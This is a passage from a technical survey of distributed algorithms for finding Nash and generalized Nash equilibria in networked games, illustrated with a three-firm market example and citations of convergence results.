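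These limits ensure that the players can follow the regularised equilibrium as it moves. In round k it moves by a distance of order 1/k, while the pull towards it has strength αₖνₖ ≈ 1/kᵃ⁺ᵇ, which falls more slowly. Since 2a > 1, the squared steps have a finite sum, which keeps the total effect of gradient noise finite. Lei and colleagues prove that the decisions converge to the least-norm equilibrium with probability one. Players may choose their own steps and regularisation weights, provided the ratio between any two players' weights tends to one. If these ratios only stay bounded, every limit point is still an equilibrium. *Distributed Computation of Nash Equilibria for Monotone Aggregative Games via Iterative Regularization* (2020), by the same three researchers, had proved convergence without noise.

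For a time-weighted average of the decisions, the expected gap is of order 1/k^(1/2−δ). One term of this bound grows like N⁵, so the bound is weak for large games. *Semi-decentralized generalized Nash equilibrium seeking in monotone aggregative games* (2020) also points out that shrinking both the step sizes and the regularisation makes such methods considerably slower.

### Averages and the last decision played

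An average can approach an equilibrium while the players' actual decisions keep circling. Each player can compute the average of its own decisions without further messages and switch to it at the end. But this does not help if the decisions take effect immediately, as when firms sell their output in every round. The network results for games without strong monotonicity differ in what they guarantee:

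| Method | Main conditions | Last decision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated direct method | monotone F, bounded sets | no guarantee | gap of order 1/k^(1/2−δ) |
| Regularised steps of Lei and colleagues | monotone F, aggregate costs, bounded sets | converges, no rate | expected gap of order 1/k^(1/2−δ) |
| Koshal and colleagues' method | strictly monotone F, aggregate costs | converges, no rate | no separate result |
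| Gadjov and Pavel's modified flow | inverse Lipschitz F, no constraints, strong coupling | converges, exponentially for linear gradients | no separate result |

Even with full information, guarantees can be weaker for the last decision than for the average. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) proved in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate in Smooth Convex-Concave Saddle Point* that the extragradient method's last decision has a gap of order 1/√k, compared with 1/k for the average. They also proved that 1/√k is the best possible order for the last decision of any method that applies the same linear update rule in every round when F is linear.

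In games that combine fast and slow rotations, the gradient shrinks faster at the averaged iterate than at the last iterate. For small steps α, each extragradient step shrinks a component that rotates at speed v by a factor of about 1 − α²v²/2. After k steps, components with v around 1/(α√k) have shrunk by only a constant factor, so their gradients are still of order 1/(α√k). Averaging the iterates cancels most of the rotation and leaves gradients of order 1/(αk) for every v.

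*Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (2020) proves the 1/√k rate for the optimistic gradient method in smooth monotone games with any number of players. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) extends this rate to constrained problems for both the extragradient and optimistic gradient methods.

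These rates hold uniformly over all games with a given Lipschitz constant. In a single unconstrained game with linear gradients, the last iterate converges linearly if the Jacobian's singular values are all positive, which is equivalent to the inverse Lipschitz condition in this case. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) studies linear rates for harmonic games, another class in which players' incentives tend to form cycles.

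## Estimating only what the costs depend on

In the basic scheme, every player stores a guess of every decision. With N players who each choose n numbers, each player's estimate vector has Nn entries and the whole network stores N²n. If each decision is a single number, the network stores 10,000 numbers for 100 players and 100 million for 10,000 players. Messages also grow with N. With 10,000 players, each player sends 10,000 numbers over each of its links in every round, or about 80 kilobytes in double precision.

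Much of this is unnecessary in games with more structure. The three firms don't need to know who produces what, because only total output affects the price. In other games, each cost depends on only a few players.

### Tracking an average

In an aggregative game, each player's cost depends on its own decision and on an aggregate of all decisions, such as

m(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ φⱼ(xⱼ),

where only player j needs to know φⱼ, the function that gives its contribution. In the simplest case φⱼ(xⱼ) = xⱼ, and m(x) is the average decision. For the three firms, the gradient is 2xᵢ + S − bᵢ, where S is total output, or three times the average.

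In the synchronous algorithm of Koshal and colleagues, player i stores its decision and a single estimate vᵢ of the average, which starts at its own decision. In every round it does three things:

1. It averages the estimates it holds and receives: v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ(k).
2. It takes a projected gradient step from its own decision xᵢ(k), using Nv̂ᵢ as the total.
3. It adds the change in its own decision to its estimate: vᵢ(k+1) = v̂ᵢ + xᵢ(k+1) − xᵢ(k).

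This technique is called dynamic average tracking. The network now stores 2Nn numbers. If each decision is a single number, that is 200 for 100 players and 20,000 for 10,000 players. Each message contains n numbers, however many players there are. Each player must know N to turn the average into a total.

Without the third step, the estimates would settle at the average of the starting decisions. With it, the mean of the estimates always equals the mean of the current decisions, provided that W is doubly stochastic. To prove this, add up the third step over all players:

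Σᵢ vᵢ(k+1) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ(k) + Σᵢ xᵢ(k+1) − Σᵢ xᵢ(k).

Every column of W sums to one, so the double sum equals Σⱼ vⱼ(k). If this equals Σᵢ xᵢ(k), the two terms cancel and leave Σᵢ vᵢ(k+1) = Σᵢ xᵢ(k+1). The sums are equal at the start, so they are equal in every round.

Let the three firms on the path start from zero with α = 0.1. After one round, their outputs and their estimates are both (1.2, 1.0, 0.8). The second round goes as follows:

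| Firm | Averaged estimate | Implied total output | Own gradient | New output | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 3.4 | −6.2 | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.0 | −5.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.6 | −3.8 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

The new outputs add up to 4.5, as do the new estimates. The outputs are already close to the full-information values of (1.86, 1.50, 1.14), while the basic scheme reached only (1.73, 1.17, 1.14). Near the equilibrium, tracking with this step size halves the error about every six rounds, compared with every 15 for the basic scheme and every three with full information. Tracking is faster than the basic scheme mainly because firms no longer average their own outputs with outdated guesses, so each gradient step takes full effect.

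The invariance also preserves errors. If firm 1's first estimate were 0.3 too high, the sum of the estimates would stay 0.3 too high forever, and the firms would settle at outputs of (2.94, 1.94, 0.94) instead of (3, 2, 1). A lost message can cause the same kind of permanent error.

### Convergence with diminishing steps

Koshal and colleagues assume that the decision sets are convex, closed and bounded, that F is strictly monotone, and that each player's gradient is Lipschitz in the aggregate. The network may change, but the links from any Q consecutive rounds must together connect all the players. The weights are doubly stochastic, and every positive weight is at least w. The step sizes αₖ never increase, and their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.

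The proof first bounds the tracking error and then shows that this error does too little damage to prevent convergence:

1. The gradients are bounded, so in each round every decision moves by at most a constant times αₖ.
2. Each move creates a tracking error, which averaging then shrinks geometrically. If eₖ is the largest error in any averaged estimate, it is at most a constant times βᵏ + Σₛ βᵏ⁻ˢαₛ₋₁, where s runs from 1 to k and β = (1 − w/(4N²))^(1/Q).
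3. The projection inequality from the full-information proof then gives, for some constants c₁ and c₂,

‖x(k+1) − x*‖² ≤ ‖x(k) − x*‖² − 2αₖ⟨F(x(k)) − F(x*), x(k) − x*⟩ + c₁αₖ² + c₂αₖeₖ.

4. The last two terms have finite sums over all rounds. For αₖeₖ, this is because the steps never increase, so αₖαₛ₋₁ is at most αₛ₋₁², and the geometric weights add up to at most 1/(1 − β).
5. The distance to x* therefore converges to some limit, and the inner products, multiplied by αₖ, have a finite sum. Since the steps have an infinite sum, the inner products must come arbitrarily close to zero. Strict monotonicity and bounded sets then imply that some subsequence of decisions converges to x*, so the limit of the distance is zero.

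The first step of the printed proof needs a small repair, because it assumes that the averaged estimates stay in the convex hull of the decision sets, and they can leave it. Suppose two players choose outputs between 0 and 1, start at 1 and 0, and each give their own estimate a weight of 0.9. If the second player moves to 1 while the first stays put, the second player's next averaged estimate is 1.08. The estimates still remain bounded, because averaging keeps shrinking the errors and no move is longer than the width of a decision set. The repair is therefore to require the gradients to be Lipschitz on a somewhat larger range.

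The bound on the tracking error is very loose. β is 0.991 on the firms' path, although averaging reduces disagreement by a third in every round.

Koshal and colleagues simulated firms that produce and sell at ten locations, with a new random tree as the network in every round. After 10,000 rounds, the average of the largest relative error was about 0.004% with 20 firms and 0.27% with 50. When every firm knew the true totals, the errors were 0.004% and 0.006%. By then, limited information made almost no difference with 20 firms, but it made the error about 40 times larger with 50. They also tested their gossip version and found that a wheel-shaped network, with one central player linked to all the others, spread information faster than a ring or a grid. They conclude that having one well-informed neighbour matters more than having many links.

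### Constant steps and two speeds

The linearly convergent method of Carnevale and colleagues, called TRADES, keeps its steps constant. Its players track the average in the same way, but each one moves only a fraction δ of the way to the result of its projected gradient step:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + δ(projᵢ(xᵢ(k) − γgᵢ) − xᵢ(k)),

where gᵢ is the player's gradient at its current estimate and γ is the step size.

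The proof uses the separation between fast estimates and slow decisions described earlier. With the decisions held fixed, the estimates converge geometrically to the true average. If the estimates were always exact, the decisions would follow damped full-information gradient play, which converges linearly when F is strongly monotone. Each system has its own Lyapunov function. When δ is small enough, the decisions change slowly enough that both convergence results still hold when the systems run together.

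When no constraint binds, moving a fraction δ of the way is the same as using the smaller step δγ. When one does, a small γ is not enough to keep the decisions slow relative to the remaining error. In the altered market where firm 3 shuts down, that firm's gradient at the equilibrium is 1.5, so once its output is below about 1.5γ, a full step takes it to zero in one round. The factor δ limits the move to a fraction δ of that remaining distance.

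The theorem requires a fixed, strongly connected network with doubly stochastic weights, though links may be one-way. F must be strongly monotone and Lipschitz on the whole space. The theorem shows that suitable limits on γ and δ exist but doesn't give a formula for them.

Carnevale and colleagues tested TRADES on 321 electric vehicles that schedule their charging over 24 hours on a Portuguese distribution grid. Each vehicle chooses 48 numbers, and the aggregate is the voltage at 94 points in every hour, or 2,256 numbers. A full estimate vector would have 15,408 entries, so tracking the aggregate reduces the number of values each vehicle estimates by a factor of about seven. The factor would be 321 if the aggregate were only as large as one vehicle's decision. The test network contained about 70% of all possible links, so the test shows little about sparse networks. *Tracking-Based Distributed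 Equilibrium Seeking for Aggregative Games* (Carnevale, Fabiani and colleagues, 2022) had added a second tracking mechanism for constraints that players share.

Doubly stochastic weights remain an obstacle on one-way networks. *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (2025) does not require them. With a constant step, its method converges at a linear rate but leaves an error that depends on how many times players communicate per iteration. With suitable steps and enough communication, it converges exactly, but at a sublinear rate.

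### Networks that are never connected at any one time

Liu and Huang (2025), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Constrained Aggregative Games*, prove exponential convergence in continuous time even if the network is disconnected at every instant. For example, the path's two links could take turns. Each player moves its decision towards the result of a projected gradient step, at a rate δ₂, and keeps two other variables:

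ṡᵢ = −a(sᵢ − φᵢ(xᵢ)) − bΣⱼ aᵢⱼ(t)(sᵢ − sⱼ) − rᵢ,

ṙᵢ = abΣⱼ aᵢⱼ(t)(sᵢ − sⱼ).

Here sᵢ is the player's estimate of the aggregate, a and b are positive gains, and aᵢⱼ(t) is the current weight of the link from player j. The first term pulls the estimate towards the player's own contribution, and the second pulls it towards the neighbours' estimates. The correction rᵢ accumulates past disagreement until it cancels the first term's pull, which would otherwise keep the estimates apart.

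The network must be balanced at every instant so that the disagreement terms cancel when summed over all players. The sum of the corrections rᵢ then stays zero if it starts at zero, for example if every player starts at rᵢ = 0. In that case, summing the first equation over all players shows that the mean of the estimates approaches the true aggregate exponentially while the decisions are fixed. Errors in the initial estimates therefore die out, unlike in the discrete-time tracking rule, but initial corrections with a nonzero sum cause a lasting error.

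Liu and Huang assume that F is strongly monotone and Lipschitz on the decision sets, that contributions change at a bounded rate, and that the links present during every time window of some fixed length together connect the players. The network must also stay unchanged for some minimum time between switches. The gradient step must be below the full-information limit, 2μ/L², and δ₂ must be small enough. The limit on δ₂ depends on a constant that describes how reliably the switching network spreads information. The proof shows that this constant exists but does not give its value, so players cannot calculate a safe δ₂ from the formula. The theorem does not cover shared constraints.

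The method uses 3Nn variables in total. Liu and Huang compare this with Nn + N²n for a method for similar networks that estimates every decision. With 100 players and single-number decisions, the totals are 300 and 10,100. *A decentralised forward-backward-type algorithm with network-independent heterogenous agent step sizes* (2025) also gives a version for aggregative games that needs fewer variables than its general algorithm.

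### When each cost depends on a few players

In many games with no aggregate, each player interacts with only a few others. *A Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Graphical Games* (2017) lets each player estimate only the decisions that affect its own cost. It uses gossip with diminishing steps, and includes a version for players who observe only their realised costs and must approximate their gradients from differences. The communication network must be designed so that each player can get the information it needs from its neighbours.

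Bianchi and Grammatico (2022), in *The END*, remove this restriction by letting players relay estimates they don't need themselves. In their framework, Estimation Network Design, the designer chooses a separate subnetwork of the existing links for each decision. Only the players in that subnetwork store and average estimates of the decision. Gradient steps work as in the basic scheme.

Suppose firms 1 and 3 no longer affect each other's costs, but both still interact with firm 2. On the path 1–2–3, firms 1 and 2 store x₁, firms 2 and 3 store x₃, and all three store x₂, for a total of seven numbers instead of nine. If firm 3 were in the middle instead, firm 2 could learn x₁ only through firm 3, so firm 3 would have to store an estimate of x₁ to relay it, and the total would be eight. With 10,000 players and ten copies of each decision, the network would store 100,000 numbers instead of 100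 million.

Bianchi and Grammatico prove linear convergence for small enough constant steps under these conditions:

- F is strongly monotone and Lipschitz, and there are no shared constraints.
- Each player stores every decision that its cost depends on.
- On each decision's subnetwork, information can travel from the player who makes the decision to everyone who stores it.
- The averaging weights are row-stochastic and meet a technical condition that makes disagreement shrink in a suitable norm.

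The technical condition holds if every subnetwork is strongly connected and all players give their own guesses some weight. It also holds if everyone who stores a decision hears it directly from the player who makes it. If every decision is shared this way, the algorithm becomes full-information gradient play. The theorem therefore covers full information, partial information and mixtures of the two, such as a game where some decisions are public. It also confirms that players using the basic scheme on a fixed one-way network need not divide their gradients by Perron–Frobenius weights.

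Storing fewer copies can also speed up convergence. With doubly stochastic weights, the matrix M_α from the direct contraction proof keeps its form, but the gain from each gradient step is divided by the largest number of copies of any decision instead of by N. Smaller subnetworks may mix faster, although removing links can also slow mixing.

In aggregative games with several separate aggregates, each agent can likewise estimate only the ones its cost depends on. Bianchi and Grammatico simulated users who send data along fixed routes, where each user's cost depends on the total traffic on the links it uses. The links had capacity limits, which the method handles with additional variables. With 12 users, each user stored estimates for an average of 2.6 links instead of 12, and the method converged more than ten times faster than the standard version. With 20 users, it reduced the total communication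 needed to reach a given accuracy by 99%.

The standard version failed to converge with 24 or more users, while the customised one still converged with 50. Both versions used the same step sizes for every number of users, so the standard version might have converged with smaller steps. The theorem for this aggregative method proves convergence but gives no rate.

Someone has to choose the subnetworks before play starts, using knowledge of the whole network and of who affects whom. Finding the subnetworks with the lowest total weight is a Steiner problem, which means connecting a given set of nodes, possibly through other nodes, with the least total weight. These problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently, but fast approximations exist, and any subnetwork that meets the connectivity conditions is good enough for convergence. Bianchi and Grammatico consider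 the effort most worthwhile when players solve the same kind of game repeatedly with changing data. If nearly every cost depends on nearly every decision, the subnetworks save little, and they suggest that the standard scheme may be more convenient.

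## Constraints that players share

So far, each player's options have not depended on the other players' choices. In many applications they do, as when firms sell into a market with limited capacity or users send data over the same link. Let K be the set of joint decisions that satisfy the individual and shared constraints. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a joint decision in K from which no player can lower its cost by changing only its own decision while keeping the joint decision in K.

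Suppose a regulator caps the three firms' total output at 5. The old equilibrium (3, 2, 1) totals 6, so it is no longer allowed. Every generalized equilibrium uses the whole cap, and a split of the 5 units is an equilibrium exactly when no firm would rather produce less. This means x₁ ≤ 3.5, x₂ ≤ 2.5 and x₃ ≤ 1.5, which infinitely many splits satisfy. These equilibria differ in the firms' multipliers, λᵢ = −Fᵢ(x), which measure each firm's marginal gain from extra capacity.

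| Outputs | Multipliers | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 1, 0.5) | 0, 3, 2 | 18.4, 4.5, 1.4 |
| (1, 2.5, 1.5) | 5, 0, 0 | 6.5, 9.4, 3.4 |
| (8/3, 5/3, 2/3) | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 | 15.1, 6.9, 1.8 |

### One price for everyone

The last row is the variational equilibrium, in which all players have the same multiplier λ for the shared constraint. Adding λ to each firm's gradient and setting the result to zero gives 2xᵢ + 5 + λ = bᵢ. The three equations sum to 25 + 3λ = 30, so λ = 5/3.

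A variational equilibrium is a point x* in K that solves the variational inequality ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in K. Every such point is a generalized equilibrium, because the inequality covers each x that differs from x* in only one player's part. The converse holds when each player has its own separate set, but it can fail when players share constraints. For example, (1, 2.5, 1.5) is a generalized equilibrium but not a variational one. F = (−5, 0, 0) there, and firm 1 cannot expand by itself, but K also contains (2, 2, 1), where its rivals have cut back, and this choice of x makes the inner product −5.

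Algorithms are designed to find the variational equilibrium because strong monotonicity of F makes it unique, and because the players then need to agree on only one price. Pavel also interprets it economically as the absence of price discrimination. The variational equilibrium is not necessarily the best outcome for the group. In the table, the firms earn 23.8 in total at the variational equilibrium and 24.3 in the first row.

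### Why separate projections no longer suffice

The projection onto K does not split into one projection per player. The nearest point of K to (3, 2, 1) is (8/3, 5/3, 2/3), so each firm's component is reduced by a third of the excess, and a firm must know the total to calculate its own reduction.

If each firm instead projected onto the outputs that the others' choices leave feasible, then from (3, 2, 1) all three would cut their output by one unit, and the total would fall to 3, further than the constraint requires. Even with better coordination, play could stop at any generalized equilibrium. At (1, 2.5, 1.5), for example, firm 1's projection undoes its gradient step, and the other two firms have no reason to change their output.

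Primal-dual methods replace the joint projection with a price. Write the shared constraint as A₁x₁ + … + A_Nx_N ≤ b. With full information, a coordinator adjusts λ while the players take projected gradient steps:

xᵢ(k+1) = projᵢ(xᵢ(k) − τ[∇ᵢJᵢ(x(k)) + Aᵢᵀλ(k)]),

λ(k+1) = max(0, λ(k) + η[A(2x(k+1) − x(k)) − b]).

The price rises when demand exceeds capacity and falls when capacity is left over. The players try to lower the product of price and output while the price update raises it, so price and output tend to circle, as in the zero-sum game with costs xy and −xy. The combination 2x(k+1) − x(k) counteracts this tendency by extrapolating the last move.

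If the firms start at (3, 2, 1) with a price of zero, τ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the price rises to 0.50, 0.85 and 1.10 in the first three rounds. Its distance from 5/3 shrinks by 30% per round.

### A copy of the price for every player

Without a coordinator, each player needs its own copy λᵢ of the multiplier, and the copies must end up equal. No player knows the total, so players cannot update their copies from it. In Pavel's method, each player knows only its own Aᵢ and a share bᵢ of the capacity, where the shares add up to b. It also keeps an auxiliary variable uᵢ with one entry per shared constraint.

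In every round, player i does three things, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of its link to neighbour j:

1. It updates its estimate vector as in GRANE, but adds Aᵢᵀλᵢ to the gradient of its own cost.
2. It adds a multiple of Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(λᵢ − λⱼ) to uᵢ.
3. It changes λᵢ in proportion to Aᵢxᵢ − bᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ) − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(λᵢ − λⱼ), then replaces negative entries with zero. In this formula, xᵢ and the u's are extrapolated as in the full-information method.

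The auxiliary variables redistribute the capacity. Suppose each firm on the path 1–2–3 has a share of 5/3. At the variational equilibrium, firm 1 produces one unit more than its share and firm 3 produces one unit less. Setting u = (1, 0, −1) then balances the third step for all three firms. In effect, firm 3 passes a unit of capacity to firm 2, which passes it on to firm 1. These transfers never change the total capacity, because the differences between neighbours cancel when summed over all players.

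Each player sends its estimate vector, multipliers and auxiliary variables to its neighbours. The third step uses the neighbours' new values of u, so each round needs two exchanges.

Pavel calls the method doubly augmented because both the decisions and the multipliers have local copies. It is a forward-backward splitting of the enlarged optimality conditions. The forward step handles the costs and the disagreement terms, and the backward step handles the projections and the rotation between decisions, multipliers and auxiliary variables. Computing the backward step directly would require solving a joint problem for the whole network. Pavel instead measures distance with a matrix that puts the equations into triangular form, so each player can solve its equations in sequence using only local data and messages. This choice of matrix also produces the extrapolation.

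The map that must be restricted strongly monotone is Rᵀ**F** + gΔ, the augmented map from the disagreement-penalty proof, rescaled so that the coupling gain g multiplies the penalty. For large enough g, it has some constant m > 0. Pavel deduces that the whole forward map B is restricted cocoercive:

⟨B(ω) − B(ω′), ω − ω′⟩ ≥ β‖B(ω) − B(ω′)‖²

for every state ω and every state ω′ in which all estimate vectors agree. For small enough steps, the distance to any resting point then never increases, and the squared changes from round to round have a finite sum. The state converges to a resting point, where all players hold the variational equilibrium and the same multiplier. This holds from any starting point on every connected undirected network, if F is strongly monotone and Lipschitz and the individual sets are compact.

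The permitted steps are small because β is at most m divided by the square of a Lipschitz constant that grows with g. For the three firms with unit link weights, the theorem covers only gradient steps of at most about 0.00009, whatever the gain.

### The proximal version

The preconditioned proximal-point method of Bianchi and colleagues handles every term in the backward step. Each player averages its guesses and solves the same small minimisation as in the version without shared constraints, with an added term (1/α)λᵢᵀAᵢy that penalises use of the shared resource. Here y is the decision being chosen and α is the weight on the cost functions, so the copies λᵢ converge to α times the multiplier of the shared constraint.

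The player then adds its weighted price differences to a running total vᵢ and changes λᵢ in proportion to Aᵢxᵢ − bᵢ − vᵢ, again with extrapolation. Since vᵢ is already the player's net transfer of capacity, players don't need to send it and exchange only their estimate vectors and multipliers, once per round. The totals vᵢ must start at zero, which Pavel's version does not require. If their sum started at 0.3, it would stay there, and the firms would settle at a total output of 5.3.

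The proof needs the complete map, including the constraints and the multipliers, to be restricted monotone. The rotation between decisions and multipliers contributes nothing to the inner product, so the augmented map need only be restricted monotone, even with m = 0. The other step sizes depend only on the link weights and the constraint coefficients. For the firms, α can reach 0.084 and τ can reach 1/3, which gives the gradient a weight of about 0.028, roughly 300 times Pavel's limit. Pavel's limit, like GRANE's, tends to zero as the number of players grows.

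Bianchi and colleagues prove that three acceleration schemes preserve convergence. One of them, overrelaxation, multiplies each move by a factor below 2. In their simulations, acceleration could halve the number of rounds. In their version for aggregative games, players estimate only the average decision.

### Why a linear rate is harder to get

The proximal method converges linearly without shared constraints, but with them Bianchi and colleagues prove only that the average squared change per round over the first k rounds is of order 1/k. Like the Krasnosel'skii–Mann bound, this bound does not limit the distance to the equilibrium.

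The continuous-time version of Pavel's method shows where the linear rate is lost. Bianchi and Grammatico take V as half the squared distance to a resting point, counting estimates, multipliers and auxiliary variables. The rotation cancels, and

V̇ ≤ −m‖z − z*‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ(λᵢ − λⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the links. The bound contains no term for the common level of the multipliers and none for the auxiliary variables. If the firms produced exactly (8/3, 5/3, 2/3) but all believed the price was 1, V would momentarily stand still.

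The system could not stay there, because the firms would expand at that price. Bianchi and Grammatico turn this observation into a proof by examining the trajectories along which V could stay constant forever. On such a trajectory, the decisions are at the equilibrium and the multipliers agree, so the auxiliary variables are constant. Any remaining excess demand would then raise some multiplier without limit, which is impossible because V bounds the distance from equilibrium, so the trajectory must be a resting point. The argument proves convergence but gives no rate, so it does not establish the robustness to disturbances that exponential convergence would bring.

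Convergence can still be linear in a particular game. In the full-information example, the price error was multiplied by 0.7 each round. But a wrong price is corrected only through its effect on the outputs, so the rate depends on how the constraint is scaled. If the same cap were written as a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≤ 5a, the factor would be 1 − 0.3a², which is close to one for small a. A larger price step would fix this case. When several constraints are nearly redundant, however, the correction can be much weaker for some combinations of prices than for others, and μ and L put no lower bound on the weakest correction.

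### Plain steps and nonlinear constraints

In *On the Convergence of Discrete-Time Primal-Dual Algorithm for Distributed GNE Seeking*, Li, Pavel and colleagues (2026) analysed the method without extrapolation. All players update from current values, so they need only one exchange per round. The shared constraints may be nonlinear, as long as they are sums of convex functions of the individual decisions. The analysis assumes that F is strongly monotone and Lipschitz, that the network is undirected and connected, and that some joint decision satisfies the constraints with strict inequality.

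The theorem covers partial information in three cases:

| Shared constraints | Steps | Starting points covered |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, twice differentiable | constant | any bounded set, with a step that depends on the set |
| The same, and Lipschitz | shrinking | all |
| Affine | constant | all |

The first result is semi-global because no single step size works from every starting point. A large multiplier scales up the curvature of the constraint, so the players overshoot. In one example, ten players on a ring have constraint functions √(1 + xᵢ²) − 2 and use a step size of 0.05. If they all start at √3 with multipliers of 58, their decisions alternate between √3 and −√3 forever. With a step size of 0.02, they converge from the same point. Affine constraints have no curvature, so they don't cause this overshoot.

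Li and colleagues prove the affine case by adding a small multiple of ⟨x − x*, Aᵀ(λ − λ*)⟩ to the squared distance. This cross term accounts for the indirect pull on the prices and compensates for the missing extrapolation. They do not give a linear rate.

The method has no individual decision sets, so the firms would have to treat xᵢ ≥ 0 as further shared constraints. Their outputs could then be negative before the method converges.

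### Keeping the constraint satisfied along the way

Primal-dual methods satisfy shared constraints only in the limit. In the full-information run from (3, 2, 1), total output is 5.37 after five rounds, which still violates the constraint. Such a violation could be dangerous for a power line or a group of aircraft.

Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, choose the multipliers so that play never leaves the feasible set. In continuous time, their players follow ẋᵢ = −∇ᵢJᵢ − Aᵢᵀλᵢ. At every instant, each player computes λᵢ from a small quadratic program instead of adjusting it gradually. For the firms, the optimality conditions of these programs add up to

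Ṡ ≤ α(5 − S),

where S is total output and α > 0 is a chosen constant. Output may grow quickly while there is plenty of spare capacity, but growth must stop at the cap. If the firms start within the cap, they stay within it. If they start above it, the excess shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). A small α also slows convergence, because the spare capacity cannot shrink faster than this when the equilibrium uses the whole cap.

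Meng and colleagues assume affine shared constraints, a strongly monotone and Lipschitz F, and a connected undirected network. They also require the rows of the constraint matrix to be linearly independent, so the matrix cannot include both the cap and all three conditions xᵢ ≥ 0, because four rows in three unknowns are always dependent.

The dynamics also extend to partial information. The bound on Ṡ does not require correct estimates, as long as each player uses the same gradient to move and to compute its multiplier. The convergence claim is asymptotic stability, which by itself guarantees convergence only from nearby states. The safety guarantee requires a feasible start. The method is also difficult to implement because each player's quadratic program contains its neighbours' multipliers at the same instant, so the players must solve their programs together.

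### Reaching the equilibrium by a deadline

Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Prescribed-Time Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, aim for players to reach a generalized Nash equilibrium at a time T chosen in advance. They use a gain that grows without limit as t approaches T. For example, the solution of ẏ = −cy/(T − t) is y(0)(1 − t/T)^c, which reaches zero exactly at T from any starting value.

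They collect the optimality conditions in a vector s that is zero at the solution, and let decisions and multipliers follow −(c/(T − t))∇V with V = ½‖s‖². If the Jacobian of s has no singular value below r > 0, then

V(t) ≤ V(0)(1 − t/T)^(2cr²).

The usual condition requires either each multiplier or its constraint's slack to be zero. A smooth function replaces this condition and makes the product of the two equal ε²/2, where ε is a small chosen number, so the players reach an approximate equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, the firms would produce about 0.003 less than the cap. Before time T, they may exceed the cap.

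In the distributed version, which handles partial information, each player runs an observer that estimates the joint decision, an optimisation law, and a process that brings the players' multipliers into agreement. The gains are set so that the observer and the agreement process run faster than the optimisation law. But ∇V also contains the effect of a player's decision on the other players' gradients. To evaluate it exactly, firm 1 would need its rivals' cost data or their current values of s, as well as estimates of their outputs.

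Mudrik and colleagues assume strong monotonicity, twice differentiable costs, convex inequality constraints, a bounded feasible set and a connected undirected network. The deadline does not depend on the starting point, but the guarantee holds only if V starts below some threshold, which their centralised analysis needs to keep the state bounded. They state that no threshold is needed for affine inequality constraints with linearly independent rows.

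This exception conflicts with the bounded feasible set. For the firms, the gradients of the cap and of the three conditions xᵢ ≥ 0 sum to zero, so all four multipliers can grow together without limit while V stays bounded. Every bounded set described by affine inequalities and equations has a similar combination of constraint gradients, so the boundedness argument is not global even in the affine case.

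The growing gain also forces a computer that follows the flow in discrete steps to keep shortening them in proportion to T − t. The deadline therefore fixes the elapsed time but not the number of gradient evaluations or messages.
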